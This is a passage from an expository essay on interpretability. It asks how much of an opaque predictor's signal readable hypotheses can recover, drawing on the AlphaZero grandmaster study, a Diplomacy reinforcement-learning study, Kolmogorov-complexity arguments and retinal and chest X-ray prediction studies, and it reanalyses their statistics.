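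Such trials need many answers because one hypothesis affects few pairs of headlines. Suppose a hypothesis favors one headline in a tenth of all pairs, that headline wins 60 percent of the time, and readers would otherwise guess at random on those pairs. Always picking the favored headline would raise their overall accuracy by one percentage point. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 39,000 answers with the hypothesis and as many without it. If they used only the pairs where the hypothesis favors a headline, the gain would be 10 points, and about 400 answers of each kind would be enough. That is a good reason to select pairs this way, but the measured gain would then be ten times the gain across all pairs.

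### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In chess, even the best players are far behind the predictor. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach grandmasters something that only AlphaZero had learned. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

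To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers looked for positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. (A gap of 75 points means that the stronger version would score about 61 percent against the weaker one.) In each position they compared the continuation that the search preferred with several that it had rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal representation that separates them:

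minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's representation of the position after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected one. As in the lasso, minimizing ‖v‖₁ leaves most entries of v at zero. An all-zero v would also satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the difference presumably has to exceed some minimum. Each direction v found this way is a candidate concept, and other positions that satisfy its inequalities serve as examples of it.

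To find which candidate concepts could be taught, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of the network as a student. It chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of a concept's positions. They trained the student to imitate the final network on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less. This selection removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

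Training on the concept's positions also improved the student's play in random positions more than training on random positions did. So the student gained general skill as well as learning the concept, and people might too.

Schut and colleagues then checked the remaining concepts for novelty. They ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main directions in which its activations varied for each set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than an equal number of human ones, however many were used. This test removed another 27.1 percent, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. Passing is only indirect evidence that people lack a concept, since grandmasters may understand ideas they rarely play.

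The four grandmasters who took part all hold or have held world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, different ones for each player, and went through three stages:

1. They solved about four puzzles per concept.
2. They studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster's choice matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is right 100 percent of the time by definition, so the published counts are enough to calculate teachability.

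| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain | Teachability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points | 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points | 38% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 points | 22% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 points | 15% |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 points | 29% |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth gain as 6 percent, apparently because they count one more solved puzzle out of 16, although this player had only 15 in the final test.)

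All four improved, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to get better or worse. Treating every puzzle as an independent trial gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 40 points for the overall gain. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error doesn't fit the other published figures. The changes for the thirteen concepts are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls, so the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker evidence than the article suggests.

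Even a real improvement may not have come from learning the concepts. The final puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They consider this less likely for players who already look for such moves routinely. That is reasonable, but they could have tested it with a control for the grandmasters, as they did for the student network by using random positions. With so few players available, each could also have solved final puzzles for a concept they hadn't studied. If they improved just as much on those, they had learned a general habit.

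The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, and nobody told them what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues chose this method partly to avoid the ways in which written explanations can fail. They describe one concept as seeming to involve exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit a great many chess positions, so an annotator could hardly use it to mark where the concept applies.

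The moves are much more specific. In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, that weakness makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

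The study is therefore modest evidence that experts can learn from a predictor that far outperforms them. It does not show whether they could have learned the same things from readable hypotheses.

### Learning from morphed faces

The people who looked at mug shots for Ludwig and Mullainathan also learned from examples and wrote their sentences only afterwards. Their accuracy on the morphed faces started slightly above chance, rose more than 10 percentage points over the first 20 pairs, and reached 67 percent after 30.

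Other participants saw 50 pairs of real mug shots, matched on gender, race and age. They also learned after each guess whether they were right and earned 5 cents for each correct answer. They guessed correctly on 51.4 percent of the last 40 pairs, so practice with real examples taught them very little. The improvement on morphed faces is therefore unlikely to have come just from getting used to the task.

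The two percentages measure different things, however. For real photographs, the right answer is the defendant whom the judge detained. For morphed faces, no judge has made a decision, so the right answer is the face the network rates as higher risk. The network would score 100 percent by that standard, so participants who went from 50 to 67 percent closed about a third of the gap. They learned to match the network's predictions, including those that are wrong about judges.

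Ludwig and Mullainathan do not appear to have tested whether practicing on morphed faces helped people do better on real photographs. The gain would probably be small. Ratings of how well-groomed and heavy-faced people look together predict judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.553, so someone who applied both features as well as the averaged ratings do would choose correctly in about 55 percent of random pairs, about 4 points above the 51.4 percent baseline. Detecting that difference would take about 2,500 guesses each from a trained and an untrained group, or just over 60 people per group if everyone judged 40 pairs. One person's impression of grooming is much noisier than an average of ten, so the actual gain would probably be smaller and the trial would have to be larger.

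### Written hypotheses about a game of Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave people sentences to read and measured whether they predicted better. They had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, to train a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. They wanted to know how the model's behavior had changed during training.

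The hypotheses came from two main sources. A language model wrote some after reading summaries of the games. For the others, a language model described the units of a sparse autoencoder and then grouped them by theme. Each hypothesis was that a particular behavior became more or less common with training.

In the trial, 32 volunteers read pairs of short passages from the games, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came later. They answered up to five questions without help, then answered the same questions with a hypothesis for each. The table shows six of the 18 hypotheses.

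| Behavior | Source | Accuracy with the hypothesis | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divides the map into spheres of control | Autoencoder | 100% | +52 points |
| Concentrates on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 points |
| Talks like an emperor | Autoencoder | 83% | +35 points |
| Offers peace to hide a planned attack | Summaries | 25% | −23 points |
| Switches to foreign languages | Autoencoder | 20% | −28 points |
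| Struggles with the tool for submitting orders (less with training) | Summaries | 0% | −48 points |

Eight hypotheses raised accuracy and ten lowered it. Average accuracy was 48.5 percent with the hypotheses and 48 percent without them, so the list as a whole did not noticeably improve people's predictions. The design should have favored the hypotheses, because people always saw them on their second look at a pair.

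The results for single hypotheses are very uncertain. With at most five such answers per person, 32 people gave at most 160, or about nine per hypothesis. Guessing alone would give the accuracies a standard deviation of about 17 points across hypotheses. The observed standard deviation was 29 points, so some of the differences are probably not due to chance, but they may come from the passages rather than the hypotheses. Each hypothesis had only five pairs, and every published change is the difference from the same overall 48 percent. A hypothesis tested on five misleading pairs would therefore look harmful even if people ignored it.

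Yan and colleagues found that several of the pairs for the hypothesis about foreign languages contained no foreign language, which is one likely reason for the losses. A regression would record the same mark for both passages in such a pair and leave its prediction unchanged. A person told to look for foreign language may instead choose a passage because of a faint resemblance.

People's opinions of the hypotheses were a poor guide to their usefulness. Three developers who had worked on the training rated a larger set and called 90 percent of the hypotheses from summaries helpful, a higher share than for either kind of autoencoder hypothesis. But five of the six hypotheses from summaries that the volunteers tried lowered accuracy. This is a reason to be cautious about other studies that rely on such ratings, including the one in which outside researchers rated 41 of 47 features of chatbot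 preferences as helpful.

The study doesn't give a value for teachability because it has no predictor that does the same task on the same short passages. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the 48 percent reflects the readers' limits or how little the passages reveal about when they were written.

### Language models as pupils

A language model can replace the human reader. Researchers give it the same cases with and without the hypotheses and calculate teachability from its accuracy. The model costs little to use and can answer thousands of questions. It answers each one with no memory of the others, so the same model can serve in every control group without practice affecting the results.

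The pupil has to be weaker than the predictor so that its predictions have room to improve. It should also not already know the hypotheses. Schut and colleagues addressed both requirements by choosing an earlier version of AlphaZero that mostly disagreed with the final one. Someone testing hypotheses about headlines could use a small language model that predicts clicks poorly without help.

Yan and colleagues ran their test on three language models and on people, with 50 pairs per hypothesis. Among the grouped autoencoder hypotheses, 26 of 29 significantly raised the models' accuracy, compared with 3 of 14 from summaries. The volunteers also did better with autoencoder hypotheses, but only 7 of the 12 they tried raised their accuracy. The hypothesis about foreign languages raised the models' accuracy by 34 points and lowered people's by 28, although the models and the people saw different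 numbers of pairs.

The chess study supports the same conclusion. A network had already learned all 13 concepts that the grandmasters studied, yet the players showed no improvement on five of them. Four puzzles per concept are too few to conclude that human players can't learn those five, but people are clearly not guaranteed to learn a concept just because one network can teach it to another.

A model might learn more than a person because it can apply a long description to hundreds of passages without getting tired, and it may read a sentence the same way as the similar model that wrote it. When a model fails with a hypothesis, the hypothesis is also more likely to be at fault than when a hurried volunteer fails, because the model has had every chance to apply it carefully. Testing hypotheses on models therefore seems most useful for discarding bad ones before people spend time on the rest.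 Researchers could also test a few hypotheses on both models and people to check whether those that help models most also help people most.

A reader can also act on the hypotheses instead of predicting with them. Yan and colleagues added ten of their hypotheses to the instructions of a language model that had not been trained on Diplomacy, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They describe ten games with the hypotheses and ten without, but their reported p-value of 0.006 matches 20 games of each kind, and ten of each would give about 0.06. The comparison also had no control group given ten plausible but useless pieces of advice, so the improvement might come partly from having more detailed instructions.

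### What failure and success leave open

A hypothesis can be true even if nobody predicts better after reading it. People may have already known it, misunderstood it, seen too few cases where it applies, or given it the wrong weight. For example, readers who are told that questions put people off might reject every headline with a question, including many that win for other reasons. Their accuracy could fall even though the regression correctly gives questions a small negative weight.

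Researchers can narrow down the cause by asking readers to mark the cases for each hypothesis before they predict the outcome:

- If their marks differ from the annotator's, the wording is probably unclear, and a definition or a few examples may help.
- If their marks agree but a regression on those marks predicts better than they do, they have trouble combining the sentences. Giving them the weights, or a shorter list, might fix this.
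- If they already predicted as well as the regression before reading anything, they probably knew what the sentences describe.

A false hypothesis can also help people predict better if it draws their attention to the right part of a case, so an improvement doesn't prove that a hypothesis is true. For example, "mentions a celebrity" might make readers look more closely at who a headline is about and notice a different feature that does affect clicks. Researchers can reduce the risk of misinterpreting an improvement by comparing the real list of hypotheses with several false lists, and by checking that people improve mainly on the cases where a hypothesis applies.

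An improvement also doesn't show that the list is complete. The grandmasters closed about 29 percent of the gap with AlphaZero on puzzles chosen to illustrate the concepts they were studying, and those concepts were a tiny fraction of what the program had learned. Even a reader who matched the predictor on every test case would show only that the list was sufficient for those cases. The predictor might rely on something else in cases the test left out.

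## Whether some signal must remain unexplained

Readable hypotheses almost always leave part of a predictor's signal unexplained. This may be because nobody has found the right hypotheses yet, or because no text short enough to read could recover the rest. The strongest argument that some signal must remain unexplained is that there are far more ways to divide cases into yes and no than there are short texts.

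### Too few short texts

A predictor that answers yes or no for each of 1,000 cases could be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different functions. With a fixed annotator, each text corresponds to only one function, which is the set of answers the annotator gives after reading it. There are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 texts of k bits or fewer, so short texts can exactly match only a tiny fraction of the functions.

Matching 900 of the 1,000 answers is easier. A text then covers every function that differs from its own on at most 100 cases. The number of such functions is

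C(1000, 0) + C(1000, 1) + … + C(1000, 100) ≤ 2^(1000 × H(0.1)) = 2⁴⁶⁹

where C(1000, i) is the number of ways to choose the i cases that differ, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.469 for p = 0.1. Covering all the functions therefore takes at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ 2⁴⁶⁹ = 2⁵³¹ texts, which means texts of about 531 bits. Shorter texts don't work for a typical function either, because all texts of up to 520 bits together cover at most one function in 1,024.

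The same calculation gives the length for other levels of accuracy. The last column assumes 13.3 bits per word, as before.

| Answers matched | Share of the improvement over guessing | Bits | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20% | 29 | 2 |
| 70% | 40% | 119 | 9 |
| 80% | 60% | 278 | 21 |
| 90% | 80% | 531 | 40 |
| 99% | 98% | 919 | 69 |

The forty words would be an arbitrary string that encodes the answers. Ordinary sentences are more predictable, so they carry less information per word. The text also has to grow with the number of cases. For a million cases, 90 percent accuracy takes 531,000 bits, or about 40,000 words, and those words would not help predict the next case.

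### Trained predictors are not typical functions

The reply to this argument is that nobody could train a predictor to compute a typical function. Such a function's answer for one case is unrelated to its answers for the others, so training data provide no information about new cases. A predictor that does well on held-out data must therefore have learned some regularity.

There are about 10⁸⁶ possible 60-character headlines, even with only 26 letters and a space. Matching a typical yes-or-no function on 90 percent of them would take more than 10⁸⁵ bits, while a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes about 10¹¹. Any predictor that fits on a computer is therefore extremely unusual among all possible functions.

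But 10¹¹ bits is still about 10 billion words. Much of what such a model stores has nothing to do with clicks, so there may be a far shorter description of its predictions about headlines. The reply refutes the claim that every predictor must have a large unexplained remainder, but it doesn't show that twenty sentences, or even a book, would be enough to explain any particular predictor.

### What Rao proved

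In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a function's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation is a function that approximates the model and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output for at least one input. If the two agreed everywhere, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple.

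A difference on one input may not matter, because a text that disagreed with a headline predictor on one pair in a million would satisfy the theorem and still recover practically all of the accuracy. Rao also gives a lower bound on the error, but only for the worst case, the largest difference on any input. With yes-or-no outputs, a single disagreement makes this error as large as possible, however rare the disagreement is.

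The same problem affects Rao's conclusion about regulation, which is that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The theorem supports this if an explanation has to be right about every input, but it doesn't rule out an explanation that is almost always right.

Rao's theorem also concerns how closely a text matches the model's predictions, not how well it predicts the outcome. A text that differed from the model only where the model was wrong would predict the outcome better than the model does.

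Rao gives a bound on average error for random yes-or-no functions but states it too strongly. Rao claims that an explanation will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs unless it is nearly as long as the full list of answers. But for 1,000 inputs, an explanation could list 600 answers and give the other 400 whichever answer is more common among them. It would get at least 800 right with little more than 600 bits. Rao's proof works only for explanations of up to about 18 percent of the full length, which fits the counting argument, where 75 percent accuracy takes about 189 of 1,000 bits.

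Another of Rao's results is more encouraging. If a model's output changes smoothly with its inputs, one can describe the model by dividing the input space into small boxes and stating one output per box. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but if 1,000-dimensional data lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, only the boxes near that surface matter, and the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. Ten divisions in each of ten dimensions still make 10 billion boxes. This is only an upper limit, and a few good sentences could do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they exist.

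### Sex from retinal photographs

The mathematics doesn't settle the question for real predictors, so it helps to look at cases where a predictor used a signal that experts couldn't name. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites evidence that ophthalmologists can't do this better than chance.

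Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated Poplin's result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then reported an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Their network correctly classified 86.5 percent of photographs similar to its training data and 78.6 percent of those from another source. Clinicians still knew of no retinal features that distinguish the sexes.

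Researchers have since traced much of this signal to features they can name. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a regression that predicts sex from 42 measurements of each photograph, including the angles of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the color at nine spots. The regression was correct for 80.4 percent of 1,653 healthy eyes from people aged 40 or older on a Japanese island. In women, the optic disc was more oval, the vessels ran closer to the center of vision and the area around the disc was greener than in men.

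Yamashita and colleagues compare their accuracy of 80.4 percent with 97 percent for the network, but the 97 percent is Poplin's AUC. Under the same assumptions as the earlier conversions, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91 percent. The measurements would then recover about 75 percent of the network's improvement over guessing, or 83 percent if Korot's 86.5 percent is used as the ceiling instead. These shares are rough because the photographs come from different populations. A network trained and tested on the islanders' photographs would give a proper ceiling.

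A person can see some of these properties directly, such as whether a disc is oval, but the regression also uses 36 color values that come from software. Someone who knew all 42 properties and looked at a photograph without that software would probably do worse than the regression.

### Skills without words and missing concepts

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) tried to put such signals into words by changing images, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with faces. They trained an image generator to preserve whatever affects a network's prediction, then searched for single properties that change the prediction. A panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers watched animations of each property increasing and decreasing and described what they saw.

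In retinal images, the panel found that more visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, made the network more likely to predict that a person was male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, so the panel suspected that the result came from a peculiarity of the dataset, such as different rates of short-sightedness in men and women. Vessel visibility may be the same property as the greener color that Yamashita and colleagues found in women, since visible choroidal vessels tend to make the retina look redder.

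In other cases the experts could see a change but couldn't describe it clearly. This supports the view that some signal depends on perceptual skill that people can't put into words. For example, people recognize a handwritten 2 but can't explain exactly how. In the blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2* (2021), Jessica quotes her co-blogger Keith, who traces the point to the psychologist Herbert Simon.

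However, "looks like a 2" is a good readable hypothesis. It doesn't need to explain how to recognize a 2, because the annotator already can. An unexplained skill is an obstacle only if the property it detects has no name or the annotator lacks the skill. The court practitioners who looked at mug shots may have been detecting a property with no name, since their guesses predicted judges' decisions but they named few features.

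Researchers can name a property that has no name yet. For example, they could call one of Lang's indescribable changes "property A", teach people to recognize it from fifty pairs of images, and have them label new photographs for it. If those labels predict the outcome, people can detect the signal, even though a text without pictures wouldn't convey it. A new name won't help if people still can't recognize the property after long practice.

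Some signal may also remain unexplained because people lack a concept that they could learn, as the grandmasters appear to have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. A new concept may take many pages to define, but after that a single word can refer to it. The counting argument still applies, because learning a concept makes some texts shorter without making most functions describable. But the length of a text depends on what its reader already knows, so signal that remains unexplained for today's readers may be explainable to readers with different training.

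### Race from chest X-rays

Researchers have made less progress in explaining how networks predict race from X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than a biological category. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists generally believe this task is almost impossible for people.

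Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone had an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. A regression on age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65, while the image networks exceeded 0.95. These factors therefore recover at most a third of the networks' improvement over guessing on the AUC scale, and about 12 percent when converted to R².

The networks also did better than chance on images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels, and removing bone density information hardly affected their performance. The signal did not depend on any one part of the image. This seems to fit the view that some signal consists of very many weak features, as in the earlier example of 10,000 equally important ones.

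But a signal that is everywhere in an image may still have a simple description. When Gichoya and colleagues divided X-rays into nine squares, a single square was usually almost as good as the whole image. If the squares had contained equal and independent evidence, a whole-image AUC of 0.95 would have meant an AUC of only about 0.71 for one square. The squares must therefore largely repeat the same information. That information could be a fine texture with thousands of components, or something as simple as the image's exposure.

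Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested how much information about race the brightness of the pixels alone contains. They kept only the number of pixels with each shade of gray. They report that the best model using these counts had an AUC of 0.77, while a network using full images from one type of scanner reached 0.99.

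The AUC of 0.77 may be a mistake. The best model is reported to have an accuracy of 68.5 percent and an AUC of 0.772, while a neural network on the same data had nearly the reverse, an accuracy of 77.0 percent and an AUC of 0.684. If the best model's two figures were swapped, its correct AUC is about 0.69. Either way, brightness contains part of the signal, but a model whose inputs are 255 counts is not yet a readable hypothesis.

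Some of the signal comes from how hospitals take X-rays. Lotter (2024) found in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* that technical settings affect the predictions. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026) in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, the direction from which the X-ray is taken contributes substantially to the signal. Hospitals often X-ray sicker patients at the bedside with portable machines, which take the image from the front instead of the back. Gichoya and colleagues assumed that imaging practices in two of their datasets didn't depend on race, but that assumption now looks doubtful.

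The panel assembled by Lang and colleagues named three properties that affected predictions of Black race: how clearly the bones show, the volume of the upper lungs and the height of the collarbone. The panel thought the last two were probably confounders. A high collarbone, for example, is typical of portable X-rays, and White patients were overrepresented among the portable X-rays in these data. The panel also warned against interpreting the difference in bones as biological, since living conditions and the equipment could cause it too.

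In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write the descriptions. The study compared X-rays that a network had confidently classified as White with those it had confidently classified as Asian. The descriptions for the White group mentioned medical devices, such as a breathing tube and its position, while seven of the top ten for the Asian group emphasized normal findings. Shen and colleagues conclude that the network relies largely on non-biological confounders.

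That conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they don't measure how well the descriptions predict race. In the earlier study, the networks still had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 among patients with no findings, so normal findings can't be the main explanation for the high accuracy. The method may also have missed subtle differences. In a test with known answers, its top description was correct for 47 percent of all comparisons and 23 percent of the hard ones.

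None of these studies combines all the named factors in one regression and compares it with a network on the same held-out images, so the share of the network's predictive signal that these factors recover remains unknown. That experiment would be more useful for understanding the unexplained part than finding another property that differs between groups.

### Simple models that match complex ones

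The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people often don't need an opaque predictor. Jessica describes how Rudin and a colleague entered a competition to explain opaque models, then found that a simple, readable model could do the task. In a comment on Jessica's post, someone who estimates fire risk for power lines reports that a logistic regression predicted as well as a model built from many decision trees.

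If a readable model is as accurate as the best opaque one, the recovered share is 100 percent, even if the two models work differently. So a readable model of the kind Rudin argues for can recover all of the signal without explaining the opaque model. This approach works best for tables in which every column already has a meaning, such as age or income. Pixels and words must first be turned into meaningful variables, and finding those variables is the hard part. For example, a simple regression did well on retinal photographs only after researchers had chosen 42 features to measure.

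The statistician Leo Breiman noted in 2001 that many different models often predict about equally well, which he called the *Rashomon effect*. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. In the counting argument, likewise, a perfect match requires texts of 1,000 bits because only one function is acceptable, while 90 percent accuracy requires only 531 bits because 2⁴⁶⁹ functions are acceptable. If 70 percent accuracy were enough, even more functions would be acceptable and 119 bits would be sufficient.

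In 2019, Semenova and colleagues suggested a practical test: train several kinds of model on the same data, and if all are about equally accurate, a simple model that matches them probably exists. Predictors of Upworthy's headlines fail this test, since a large model trained on clicks was far more accurate than a regression on words and phrases. A simple model might still match the best one, but this result removes one reason to expect that.

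### Long texts and machine readers

The limit on length may also be less strict than it looks, because a language model can apply a text too long for any person to apply. Imitative generalization depends on this possibility. In the earlier example where the importance of the kth feature falls as 1/k, recovering 90 percent of the signal takes more than 3,700 hypotheses, or about 22,000 words at six words each. A person could read them in an afternoon but would lose track trying to apply them all to even one headline, while a language model and a regression could apply them all to every headline.

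People could then check any single sentence, but its effect would be hard to verify. If the predictor has an R² of 0.26, the 3,700th hypothesis adds about 0.000007 to it. Detecting that would take roughly a million pairs of headlines, far more than Upworthy's experiments provide. The list could still work as a whole, because many weak features can improve a regression without evidence that each one matters, but readers would have to accept thousands of sentences that nobody could confirm individually.

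Long texts therefore increase the recovered share more than they improve human understanding. They could still be useful for oversight, because someone worried about a particular property could search 3,700 sentences for it, which is impossible with billions of unlabeled parameters.

### Three kinds of remainder

The same unexplained 40 percent can have very different causes:

| Remainder | What it means | Evidence for it |
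| --- | --- | --- |
| Undiscovered | Nobody has yet written a short text that would recover the signal and that people could apply | A new search finds such a text |
| Unusable | A text recovers the signal when a machine applies it, but no person could apply it | People fail with the text even after training and with plenty of time |
| Incompressible | No text below a given length recovers the signal, whoever applies it | Many different searches stop at the same point, although they find known descriptions of similar length |

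A remainder can contain all three kinds of signal. The part of the retinal signal that people have since named was undiscovered in 2018. The color values that software measures may be unusable to someone who has only the photograph. The X-ray signal could still be any of the three, because researchers have tried few descriptions and measured hardly any of them.

Signal can be unusable without being incompressible, because a person may be unable to apply even a short text. For example, "answer yes to case n if the nth binary digit of pi is 1" describes a function that looks random. A computer can apply this rule easily, but a person without a computer could work out only the first few digits. To test for unusable signal, researchers can give people and a language model the same sentences and the same cases. An advantage for the model is evidence of unusable signal only if its marks don't contain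 its own guesses about the outcome. People should also have time to practice, because otherwise a lack of training could look like a permanent limit.

Undiscovered signal is the easiest kind to demonstrate, since one sentence that describes it is enough. Incompressible signal is the hardest, because no general procedure can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, so researchers usually can't prove that no shorter description exists. They can only show that one is less likely to exist by searching in different ways, with stronger language models and more data, and not finding one.

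Researchers could also gather evidence by training a series of ever smaller networks to imitate the original. If a network with only a few units is nearly as accurate as the original, as happened in some reward-learning tasks, the signal has a short description, though people may not be able to read it. If accuracy falls steadily as the networks shrink, the signal probably consists of many parts, although a better training method might find a small network that works.

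A better predictor raises the ceiling, so the recovered share falls even if the hypotheses are as good as before. When researchers adopt a new predictor, they should therefore keep the old one as a second ceiling and report the improvements in percentage points as well as the ratio.

They can then repeat the search for hypotheses with the new predictor as a guide. If new hypotheses soon recover most of the additional accuracy, that signal was only undiscovered. If machine annotators recover it with longer lists of hypotheses while trained people can't, more of the signal is becoming unusable. If neither makes progress over several generations of predictors and language models, the case for incompressible signal gets stronger.

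The unexplained signal doesn't have to grow as predictors improve, because a better predictor is sometimes easier to describe. A network that has only partly learned to add two numbers may make mistakes in a complicated pattern that would take pages to describe. Once it always gets the right answer, "adds the two numbers" describes its behavior completely.
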